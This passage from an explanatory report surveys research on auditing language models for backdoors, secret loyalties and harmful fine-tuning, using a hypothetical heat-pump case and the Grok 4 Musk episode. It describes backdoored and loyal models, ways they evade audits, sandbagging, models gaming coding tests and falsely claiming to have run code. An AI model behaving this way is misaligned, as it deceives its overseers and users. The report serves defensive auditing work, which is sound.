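The activation difference lens looks inside the two networks while they process the same text. The auditor runs both on thousands of texts that have nothing to do with the suspected behavior, and averages the activations at each layer ℓ for each of the first few token positions p. The difference is

δ(ℓ, p) = average activation_new(ℓ, p) − average activation_old(ℓ, p)

Because δ is a list of numbers, the auditor has to translate it into words. The auditor usually feeds it into the network's last step, which normally converts activations into token scores, and reads off the highest-scoring tokens. The auditor can also add δ to the new model's activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the training taught it.

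The translation can be poor because the difference comes from the middle of the network, and the later layers would normally transform it. In the whale model, the first whale-related word was 131st on the list. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a better translation, which estimates the average effect of the later layers, and the word rose to second place. The better translation didn't always help. On a model whose backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, the first relevant word never ranked higher than about 1,500th on the ordinary version's list with either translation.

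### Comparing weights

An auditor can also subtract the old weights from the new ones without running either model on any text. A network's layers contain matrices of weights, and singular value decomposition breaks the change in a matrix into simple parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part describes something the layer learned to do. When the layer's input matches the pattern v₁, the changed weights add to its output in the direction u₁, with strength σ₁. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the four largest parts for each matrix that writes to the model's running state, and translated their output directions into words.

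They tested this on five backdoors, one of which they trained in two ways. Each of the resulting six had an ordinary version and a version meant to be harder to find, making 12 settings. With the better translation, a word that described the backdoor was among the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of a model that criticizes Elon Musk whenever a prompt mentions him, where the first such word was 20th.

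These results are impressive, but the researchers knew which words to look for. In the whale model, the list began with "whale", "the" and "for", and an auditor would have to guess that "whale" was the important one. All the models also came from the same base model, which has 4 billion weights. Each was trained only once, so small differences in rank between the methods may be due to chance.

An insider who knows which comparison the auditor will use can also defeat it. None of the methods in the study withstood every attempt, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using weights together with activations or outputs.

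Microsoft researchers reported in 2026 that a person can change a model's behavior by editing its weights directly, and that ordinary training spreads its changes more widely across the weights. A concentrated change is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering, because LoRA fine-tuning, which many developers use for ordinary work, produces concentrated changes by design.

### AuditBench

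Researchers have mostly tested each auditing tool on their own models, which makes the results hard to compare. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a common set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, inventing citations about AI safety or a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behavior, they trained four models based on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. Two learned the behavior from example conversations and two from documents that described it. Further training, in a milder and a stronger form, then taught the models not to confess.

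The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the most effective tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another language model to write many openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. The suspect model sometimes responded with text resembling its training data.

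On AuditBench, the best black-box tools did better than white-box tools, which look inside the model, although Banerjee and Aarne had expected white-box methods to find what black-box tests miss. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing. On the models that had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

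Part of the problem was that the auditor made poor use of the evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to specific tests. A tool showed the auditor that the model's activations related to the inputs and outputs of programming competitions, but the auditor often asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A human expert or a more capable model than Haiku 4.5 might have done better.

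Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations, but none of them compared a model with its earlier version, so the results don't show how well model diffing would work on AuditBench. Every model in the benchmark also has a hidden behavior, so an auditor that always reported one would never be wrong about whether one existed. Because the auditor had ten guesses, a successful run could include nine wrong ones.

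### What the benign controls showed

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a matched control model for every backdoor to test whether a method detects the backdoor or merely the training that came with it. Each control was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The control for the whale model worked as they had hoped, since no method ranked whale-related words highly for it.

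For the model whose backdoor turned off its refusals, comparing weights put words about refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical", near the top of the list. In the LoRA version, the same words ranked just as high for the control, which had also learned to refuse harmful requests. The method had detected that the training involved refusals, not that a trigger could switch them off.

A search for the triggers themselves had the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words that the changed weights respond to strongly, and for three of the backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. But the same words also ranked highly for the control models, whose training data contained them just as often. To show that a word is a trigger, the auditor would have to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behavior changes.

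These controls still omit an important case, a model openly trained to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect their methods would rank the same words just as highly for such a model. In the Norvane case, this is the model the product team made with its 400 approved answers. No comparison of weights could distinguish it from the model the same run would have produced if the engineer had secretly added those answers instead.

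### A score for harmful fine-tuning

The most carefully controlled study so far, *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), tests only whether the weights show that somebody trained a model to comply with harmful requests. Bao, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune three groups of reference models from the same base model, training one to comply with harmful requests, one to refuse them, and one to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. They average the weight changes within each group to get μ_C for compliance, μ_S for refusal and μ_B for ordinary tasks. They then average the last two to get a harmless reference, μ_N = (μ_S + μ_B)/2.

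To audit an unknown model, they find the mixture of the two references that comes closest to its weight change:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

Neither coefficient can be negative. The score is

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

If the best fit has γ_C = 0.3 and γ_N = 0.9, for example, the score is 0.25. Models trained on a larger share of harmful examples get higher scores, though a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful. Across 760 models, based on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the rank correlation between the share of harmful examples and the score was at least 0.986 for each base model.

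A larger share of harmful answers also means more harmful questions in the training data, so the score might have reflected the questions rather than the answers. Bao and colleagues tested this with matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained with the same questions, harmless examples, data order, random seed and settings, but one was trained on answers that complied with the harmful questions and the other on refusals. As the share of harmful questions grew, scores rose for the models trained to comply, while scores for the models trained to refuse stayed low and generally fell.

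The table gives the AUROC for each test, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Bao and colleagues' score | Size of the weight change | Singular-value method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data as the references | 0.911 | 0.709 | 0.586 |
| Matched compliance and refusal | 0.988 | 0.744 | 0.566 |
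| A different harmful dataset | 1.000 | 0.643 | 0.613 |
| New data with no shared prompts | 1.000 | 0.704 | 0.661 |

On the new data, the unrounded figure is 0.9998. The score probably isn't better on unfamiliar data, since the tests also use different harmless models for comparison. The singular-value method may be better than it looks here, because Bao and colleagues had to apply it to matrices it wasn't designed for.

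The method did much worse on a new kind of tampering. Bao and colleagues trained backdoored models that gave toxic answers almost every time the trigger was present and almost never without it. The AUROC was 0.232, so the backdoored models usually got lower scores than the clean ones. Adding a reference for this backdoor, built from 24 models per base model, raised the AUROC to 0.721. Near-perfect results on unseen data therefore don't imply that the method would catch tampering it has no reference for.

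The score is good evidence that a model was trained on a particular kind of content, but not of whether the training was authorized. A model trained to comply with harmful requests would get the same high score whether a saboteur trained it or a safety team did so with permission, for use in testing. A model that favors Norvane might get a low score. An auditor could build references for Norvane, but would have to know what to look for. The study covers only fine-tuning on example answers, on models with up to 32 billion weights. Bao and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and training in several stages to future work.

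### Agents that audit fine-tuning jobs

Some developers let customers fine-tune their models, and customers can use this to remove a model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent built to detect such attempts. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, run a test of harmful requests and write code. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

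The agent audited eight harmful fine-tuning jobs and five benign ones, 20 times each. The harmful jobs all used training examples that got past ordinary content filters. In one, the model learned to answer harmful questions in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from the training examples and used it to ask both the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one answered the question.

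Using all its tools, the agent gave a score of 9 or 10, which counted as an alarm, in 56.2% of its audits of harmful jobs and in one of its 100 audits of benign jobs. Counting only scores of 10 would have avoided that one false alarm, but the detection rate would have fallen to 6.2%. The results are therefore quite sensitive to the choice of benign jobs.

Egler and colleagues found that some of the high scores for benign jobs were reasonable. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Another had learned to write insecure code for teaching purposes. The agent was right that these models could do some harm, but nobody had tampered with them.

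The agent caught 23.1% of the harmful jobs when it could only read the training data, but 1.4% at the same false-alarm rate when it could only question the two models. The data helped the agent work out ciphers and triggers that it could then try on the models. An outside auditor without the data should expect results closer to 1.4%, at least from this kind of agent.

The instructions for the risk score cover refusals, harmful answers and misaligned behavior, but not who wrote the examples or whether that person hid anything. So the agent would probably give a low score to a model that recommends one heat pump too often, even if an engineer had taken a bribe to make it do so.

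### How quickly a model learns a behavior

A model that already has a hidden tendency may need less training to show it openly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this to look for behaviors without knowing what triggers them. They fine-tune the suspect model on a few hundred blatant examples of a behavior, but update only a small, random fraction p of the weights. A judge model then scores how strongly the behavior appears. To compare different models and behaviors, they divide this score by the score after training all the weights available for training:

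R = score with fraction p / score with all trainable weights

If R is close to 1, the model needed only a few of its weights to learn the behavior, which suggests that it already had the tendency.

Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers, for example by ignoring obvious dangers or leaving a task half finished. The other, the control, was trained on the same requests but always behaved well. The researchers couldn't tell the models apart with any of ten prompting techniques. But when they fine-tuned 5% of each model's weights on examples of the bad behavior, the model with the hidden behavior showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs.

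The controls might have learned more slowly just because they had been trained to behave well, so Kane and colleagues also trained each of the five misbehaving models on all five behaviors. Four of the models learned their own hidden behavior almost as fully with 5% of the weights as with all the weights, but this was not true of the other behaviors. The exception was the model whose hidden behavior was leaving tasks unfinished, which was hard for every model to learn with so few weights.

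The method also distinguished the 14-billion-parameter versions of seven AuditBench models from their base model. This is weaker evidence because the researchers had picked models that showed their behavior clearly, and the base model had received no extra training. A harmless fine-tune on similar topics would have been a better control.

Kane and colleagues then tested models in which nobody had planted a behavior for the study. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the trainable weights, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0 for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. Similarly, Gemma 3, an open Google model, needed fewer weights to learn to express distress than to learn to answer in Greek. These are useful findings about the models, and they also show that a positive result doesn't imply tampering.

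An auditor could use the method to test whether a model already tends to favor Norvane, using blatant advertisements as the training examples. The method wouldn't reveal what triggers the preference or whether an approved change caused it. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behavior.

### Why laboratory models are easier

Almost all of these results come from models that researchers trained to do one unusual thing. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this narrow training may leave a small, recognizable change, making a model easier to audit than one whose bad behavior developed more diffusely. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect and recommending mixing in unrelated data.

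When Kocher and colleagues mixed unrelated data with the unusual data, the activation difference lens got worse. Diff Mining held up better and beat it at every mixture they tried, but even their most diluted mixture had only two parts unrelated data to one part unusual data. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If a developer used 500,000 examples in post-training, the 400 Norvane answers would make up 0.08% of them, 1/250 of the lowest share in these studies.

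Dilution is a particular problem for methods that examine only the largest changes. Suppose six approved changes each add a part of size 10 to the difference in some matrix, and the Norvane answers add a part of size 1. An auditor who reads the four largest parts will learn about some of the approved changes and nothing about Norvane. Reading more parts would help, but each brings another list of words to interpret, and many of the smaller parts may be noise.

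A real release also changes many things at once, so the auditor will find plenty of differences unrelated to tampering. Even a comparison of two minor Gemini revisions found new behaviors involving tables and equations.

If the auditor can retrain, comparing the released model with a control run of the declared recipe would be better than comparing it with the previous release. Both models include the approved changes, whose effects should mostly cancel out. Several control runs would also show how much runs vary without tampering. This comparison will still miss tampering that is part of the declared recipe, such as the engineer's bonus in the reward code.

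### How many alarms are true

Suppose a future test, much better than any of these, detects 95% of tampered training runs and raises a false alarm on only 1% of honest ones. Suppose also that one run in 1,000 has been tampered with. All three numbers are invented. Among 100,000 runs, the test would flag 95 of the 100 tampered ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 8.7%, would be correct. If the detection rate were 56.2%, as Egler and colleagues measured, about 5% of the alarms would be correct.

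A second test can greatly improve this if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Suppose it has the same error rates and the auditor applies it only to the flagged runs.

| | Tampered runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Two independent tests | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two tests that share half their false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |

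Bayes' rule gives the same result. Each alarm multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.95/0.01, or 95, so odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 10.5 after one alarm and 9 to 1 after two. But an auditor who requires both alarms misses about 10% of the tampered runs instead of 5%.

Two model diffing methods would probably give an auditor results closer to the last row of the table, because an approved change that affects refusals could set off both the weight and activation comparisons for the same reason. Rerunning the same agent on a job gives even less independent evidence. A second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as the records of who changed the recipe. Testing only runs that are already suspicious also helps. If one in 20 of those runs involved tampering, a single alarm from the invented test would be right about 83% of the time.

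These calculations need a false-alarm rate, and nobody has measured one for commercial training runs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would have to test about 300 honest runs without any false alarms. Egler and colleagues had only five benign jobs, and auditing one job 20 times provides little evidence about other jobs. Even if the agent had never raised a false alarm on these five, the true rate among similar jobs could have been as high as 45% at the same confidence level.

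## Testing whether the changed behavior favors a particular actor

A new version of a model may mention Norvane more often than the old one did, but many harmless updates could cause that. To assess intent, an auditor needs to know whether the new version helps Norvane in situations where it wouldn't help any other company. The side effects of training usually depend on features that many companies share. A reward for detailed technical support, for example, should help every manufacturer with a good manual. A change that helps one company under one condition, but not its closest rivals, is much harder to produce by accident, which makes it the strongest behavioral evidence of intent.

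### Swapping the names

In a matched-principal test, the auditor writes scenarios in which somebody stands to gain from the model's answer. The auditor runs each scenario with the suspected principal's name and again with the names of similar actors, or substitutes, changing nothing else. Both versions of the model answer every scenario. If F(x) is the percentage of answers that favor actor x, the excess favor for the suspected principal A is

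E = [F_new(A) − F_old(A)] − average over substitutes s of [F_new(s) − F_old(s)]

Subtracting the old version's rate removes any preference that the update didn't cause. Subtracting the average change for the substitutes then removes any effect of the update that would have helped whichever actor was named.

In the Norvane case, the auditor could write scenarios that describe a heat pump's price, efficiency and technical support, and present each description under Norvane's name and under its rivals' names. Suppose the old version recommends the pump 22% of the time under every name. If the new version recommends it 32% of the time under every name, E is zero and something in the description, such as the technical support, caused the increase. If the new version recommends it 32% of the time under Norvane's name and 22% of the time under the other names, E is 10 points and the name itself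 caused the increase.

With 1,000 scenarios and ten substitutes, the standard error of E is about 2 points. That figure ignores differences between real companies, which will make some names gain more than others from any update. Using ranks is therefore safer, as it is with control runs. If the auditor picked Norvane before seeing the results, and an untampered update is equally likely to favor any of 20 names, Norvane will rank first one time in 20.

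A large E counts against an accidental explanation of the shift toward Norvane, but not against an authorized one. The product team's 400 corrected answers concerned Norvane alone, so they would also produce a change specific to Norvane. The auditor should therefore keep the name fixed and vary the circumstances. The corrections should help Norvane whoever is asking. If the model favors Norvane when a hospital is about to sign a large contract, but not when a student asks the same question, the corrections don't explain the pattern.

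Testers can also reverse the scenario so that the user wants help with something that would hurt Norvane. A model that has only become more forthcoming about Norvane will help in both cases.

Searching for a trigger is a poor substitute for these comparisons. Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a secretly loyal model may not consistently link particular inputs to harmful outputs, the kind of link most backdoor searches try to find. He recommends looking for systematic patterns of behavior instead.

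### A loyalty that ordinary scores miss

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger, measures how well black-box audits detect a loyalty of this kind. Its loyal models encourage extremists to act on behalf of one politician. They are versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model, in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights.

The three models showed the behavior in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of test conversations where the user held extreme views and those views favored the politician the model favored. They behaved normally in 97.5% to 98.5% of conversations where the user didn't hold extreme views, and in 99% to 100% of those where the extreme views favored a different politician. An auditor who happened to test conversations that met both conditions would be very unlikely to miss the loyalty.

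On ordinary chats, the models behaved almost the same as the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.006 nats per token in every case, and 0.0043 for the 7-billion-weight model. This divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token. In text written by the original 7-billion-weight model, each token therefore multiplies the odds that the original, not the loyal version, wrote it by about 1.004 on average. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 would take about 700 tokens and access to both models' probabilities.

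Even that would show only that the models differ, as they do after any update. Both models would probably score about the same on a benchmark of ordinary questions, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

### How much the auditor has to know

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as if they were outsiders with different amounts of information. They asked each model directly about its loyalties, started its answer with the beginning of a confession, and put a similar beginning into what looked like a private scratchpad. They also had it continue plain text outside the chat format and write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 answers, or 150 per model at each level of knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed the loyalty, after the researchers checked them by hand.

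| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Original models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Both the condition and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

Telling the auditors the condition but not the politician's name did not improve their results. With the name, their best result from any one method was 17% (5 of 30 answers), which came from asking the 7-billion-weight model direct questions. This suggests starting an audit from a list of possible principals. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that such a list would be fairly short, covering the developer's employees, government officials and other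 people in the supply chain.

A confession needs careful checking. Across the whole study, the model that judged the answers flagged 106 as confessions, but only 71 held up when the researchers read them. Models often invent a hidden loyalty when asked a leading question. If an auditor asks "Do you secretly serve Norvane?" and the model says yes, the auditor learns very little. A correct detail that the auditor didn't supply, such as the condition that triggers the loyalty, would be much stronger evidence.

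Petri, an auditing agent from Anthropic, did no better without full information. It made up scenarios and held 20 conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. Its ratings didn't reliably separate the loyal models from the originals until it knew both the politician and the condition. When it knew both, the three loyal models showed the behavior in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, presumably because it helped with extreme requests whoever they favored. An auditor who looked only at the rate for one politician would have judged that model more likely to be loyal than the version that was.

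Swapping the names helps to avoid this mistake. On the 7-billion-weight model, with the condition known, the five questioning methods revealed a loyalty to the true principal in 18% of 50 answers, compared with 4% to 8% for four substitute politicians. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 18% against 8% about one time in four. When the substitutes are pooled, the comparison is 9 of 50 answers for the true principal against at most 14 of 200 for the substitutes, a gap that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. Three of Petri's four ratings also separated the true principal from the substitutes.

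When Petri was given the principal but not the condition, it rated the true principal and the substitutes about the same. So the auditor has to search through conditions as well as names, and there are many possible conditions even though the list of names may be short. With 30 possible principals, 20 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the search takes 12,000 long conversations. The auditor also has to correct for making 600 comparisons. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search impractical and suggest ranking the candidates by how plausible the threat is.

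### Choosing the substitutes

A fourth loyal model in the study was less selective, and its mistakes can help in designing tests. It showed the behavior in 77% of conversations that met both conditions and in 19% of conversations about other politicians. The judge was least reliable on the latter group, so the true figure there may be nearer 13%. The politicians the model wrongly favored tended to resemble the intended one. It encouraged extreme acts in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another.

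An auditor who used only close allies as substitutes might therefore conclude that the model wasn't loyal to anyone in particular, while one who used only distant figures might name the right politician but miss that the model favored the whole camp. It makes sense to include both kinds, which for Norvane could mean a few rivals with similar products and prices and a few companies that have nothing to do with heating.

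The same model also encouraged extreme acts in 39% of conversations where the user expressed extreme views against the politician it was supposed to favor. It had apparently learned to respond to extreme talk about that politician, whether the user was for or against them. An auditor therefore has to check that the suspected principal gains from the behavior, as well as count how often the behavior involves that principal.

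A negative result from any of these tests is fairly weak evidence against tampering, because somebody who knows the auditor's scenarios can keep adjusting the model until it passes them. One test proposed in the essay on planted goals is to tell the model "I am X" for each candidate actor X and see whether it becomes more willing to help with something harmful. But according to the same essay, a competent attacker would have trained against such an obvious test. The auditor should therefore keep the scenarios secret from anyone who worked on the model.

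### Reading the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each of several data mixes and rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They counted how many of the conversations with the top rating came from the poisoned part of the mix.

| Share of the mix that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
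|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Models trained on these mixes still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that met both conditions, and they were even harder to catch by questioning. Direct access to the data was therefore much more useful than further questioning.

The percentages fell because the samples contained fewer poisoned conversations, not because the monitor got worse at recognizing them. In every sample, it gave the top rating to two ordinary conversations and caught roughly 40% of the poisoned ones. If these rates held for the 400 Norvane answers in a dataset of 500,000, the monitor would flag about 160 of them along with some 10,000 ordinary examples, so fewer than one flag in 60 would be correct. This estimate is rough because it is based on nine correct flags and six false ones.

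It is also too optimistic about Norvane. The poisoned conversations in the study showed an assistant urging people towards political violence, and Lamerton and Roger reasonably say that finding even one should start an investigation. But a polite answer that recommends a heat pump would get a score of 1. Lamerton and Roger expect that a more sophisticated attacker could write data that evades this kind of monitoring entirely.

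### Auditors who didn't know what to look for

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind exercise in which four human teams investigated a model without being told what was wrong with it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the setup. The model exploited the biases of reward models and concealed that it did so. For example, it had learned to put chocolate into recipes that didn't need it, because it had been trained on text saying that reward models give higher scores to such recipes.

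Access to the training data seems to have been decisive. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the auditors identified the hidden goal after they found the data that had implanted it. Tools for looking inside the network could also recover the goal. Questioning the model was much less effective on its own, and Lamerton and Roger report a 0% success rate for direct interrogation under realistic conditions. The better of two indirect methods, which had the model continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples.

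Even that may have depended on the particular model. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 and trained it to resist questioning, both indirect methods failed almost completely. They found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the biases, but they didn't repeat the exercise with human teams, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone find the goal.

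A matched-principal test would have found nothing here, because the hidden goal didn't favor any person or company. The test detects loyalties, so it will miss sabotage or a model that has picked up some other goal.

The 2025 exercise also gave the teams a model that did have a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later exercise that included honest models. The auditors had to say which models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests, and they couldn't compare a suspect model with its original version. At one stage they put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and at 25% for one of the sandbagging models. This suggests that people looking for a hidden objective can wrongly conclude that a model has one.

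### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

The Grok 4 case shows how much such evidence can establish about a commercial model. xAI released the model on July 9, 2025. Two days later, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described in *Grok* how he had asked it, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The model searched the social network X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject. It wrote in its visible reasoning that his stance "could provide context, given his influence," and then answered "Israel."

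Others soon found the same thing. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about the conflict concerned Musk's views. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behavior with the question "Should we colonize Mars?" But the model didn't refer to Musk when someone asked for the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

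This looks like a principal and an activation condition. Many people have published opinions about Gaza, but the model looked up the owner of the company that made it.

xAI gave an innocent explanation on July 15. When a user asked for the model's opinion, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as a product of xAI it should find out what the company or Musk had said. Several details support this:

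- The system prompt didn't mention Musk. It told the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question.
- When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support," the model wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. xAI's explanation predicts a difference of this kind, because the new question no longer asks for the model's own view.
- In another user's test, the model looked for earlier statements by Grok and answered "Palestine." That would be odd for a model built to follow Musk, but not for one trying to find out what it is supposed to think.
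- The model displayed its searches to anyone who opened its reasoning.

None of this is conclusive, because most of the tests were single attempts with a model whose answers vary, and the question about Mars doesn't obviously ask for the model's own opinion. Before this, xAI had to remove the prompt line that protected Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. The Decoder reports that in tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The cause of that change is not public. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model came out without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and testing. xAI produced a model card in August.

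The published tests varied the question but not the model's supposed maker. A better experiment would give the same weights a system prompt saying that a different company, with a different famous owner, had built the model. If xAI's explanation is right, the model should start searching for the other owner's posts. If somebody trained it to defer to Musk in particular, it should keep searching for Musk's. A switch to the other owner would be fairly strong support for xAI's explanation, but continued searches for Musk would be ambiguous, since training may have fixed the model's identity as Grok too firmly for a system prompt to override.

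An accident still seems more likely, mainly because the model did it openly. xAI's remedy doesn't help settle the question. xAI added an instruction to rely on the model's own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, which would suppress the behavior whatever the cause. A comment in the prompt read "a fix to the underlying model is in the works," so xAI evidently thought the cause lay in the weights. Outsiders couldn't check this because they could read the prompt but not the training data.

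### Innocent routes to favoritism

A model can come to favor someone without anybody intending it, in several ways that an auditor can test.

| Innocent explanation | What the auditor changes | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows more about one actor | Puts the same facts about every actor into the prompt | The gap shrinks |
| The training text is kinder to one actor | Tests many actors, and the model from before post-training | Favor follows general reputation, and the gap is already there |
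| The model takes its maker's side | States a different maker | Favor moves to the new maker |
| The model helps almost anyone | Swaps the names | The rates are similar |
| The model favors a whole group | Adds substitutes from inside and outside the group | Others in the group gain too |

The essay on planted goals gives several reasons why a model might become loyal to its maker by accident. The model can identify the company that built it, so "advance the interests of the CEO" is a simple goal for it to learn. Training might also reward answers that happen to please the CEO. And people and fictional characters are often loyal to their creators, so a model trained on their words may imitate them.

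The essay argues that a loyalty is less incriminating the more prominent the principal is in the training data. By this standard, Grok's interest in Musk is among the least suspicious kinds of favoritism. A preference for an engineer whom the training data barely mention, or for a small company in which that engineer secretly holds shares, would be much harder to explain innocently.

Signs of concealment add to the suspicion. A model might favor Norvane only with customers who are unlikely to compare notes, stop when the conversation looks like a test, and deny having any preference. Each of these could be a coincidence, but together they suggest that somebody designed the behavior to avoid detection. An employee might claim that the behavior leaked from a model organism built for safety research. The essay argues that this explanation probably wouldn't hold up, and investigators can easily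 check it, because an approved experiment should have left a proposal, a budget and files.

Even a perfect result from these tests identifies only the actor who benefits. Norvane's managers may know nothing about the engineer who added the bonus. A rival could also plant a clumsy preference for Norvane, hoping an auditor will find it and blame the company.

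## Records of who changed what, and who approved it

To get from Norvane to the engineer who added the bonus, the auditor needs records the developer kept while training the model. These records are also the main evidence about whether the change was authorized. The most useful kind is a provenance record, a protected record of where a training input came from, who changed it and who approved it.

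### What to record

The record of each change to an input needs seven fields. The right-hand column gives example entries for the 0.05 bonus, which the engineer hid in a change to the reward code.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the exact file | Hashes of the reward code before and after |
| Origin | The earlier version, or the supplier | Version 29 of the reward code |
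| Author | The person or program that made the change | The engineer |
| Stated purpose | The author's own description | "Speed improvements" |
| Approver | Who accepted the change, and what they saw | A code reviewer, who saw every changed line |
| Time | When the author submitted it and the approver accepted it | Tuesday, 18:40 and 18:43 |
| Runs | Every training run that loaded the file | The run that produced the new version |

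The engineer's false statement of the change's purpose is the best evidence of intent here. According to the recorded times, the reviewer spent three minutes on the change, and was either careless or complicit.

The inputs differ in what the hash has to cover and what else is worth writing down.

| Input | What the hash covers | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | Every example, in order | Who or what wrote each example; how many the author added, changed and removed |
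| Filter | Its code, cutoffs and any model it uses | How many examples it removed |
| Labeling instruction | The exact text given to raters or a grading model | Which raters or model used it, and when |
| Reward model | The file of weights | The preference pairs and starting model behind it |
| Code | The whole codebase and its software libraries | The lines that changed |
| Settings | The data mix, repetitions, β and random seeds | Changes made while the run was in progress |

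Training settings are easy to leave out of these records. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry group, recommends recording the data mix cryptographically, because someone could bias a model by changing only the proportions of its training data.

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) lists the fields that Google keeps for its own models and datasets. These fields include an owner, dates, a location, a content hash and a version number that is unique across the company. The coalition's list adds where the data came from and how the developer processed them. Neither list has a separate field for why someone made a change or who approved it, so an auditor could use these records to find the 400 Norvane answers but would have to look elsewhere for evidence that someone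 authorized them.

Records of training data also tend to be worse than records of code. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, people often clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number. Training can also involve improvised steps that nobody writes into a central configuration.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, for example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a dataset's hash today matches the one recorded in March, the auditor can safely assume the contents haven't changed.

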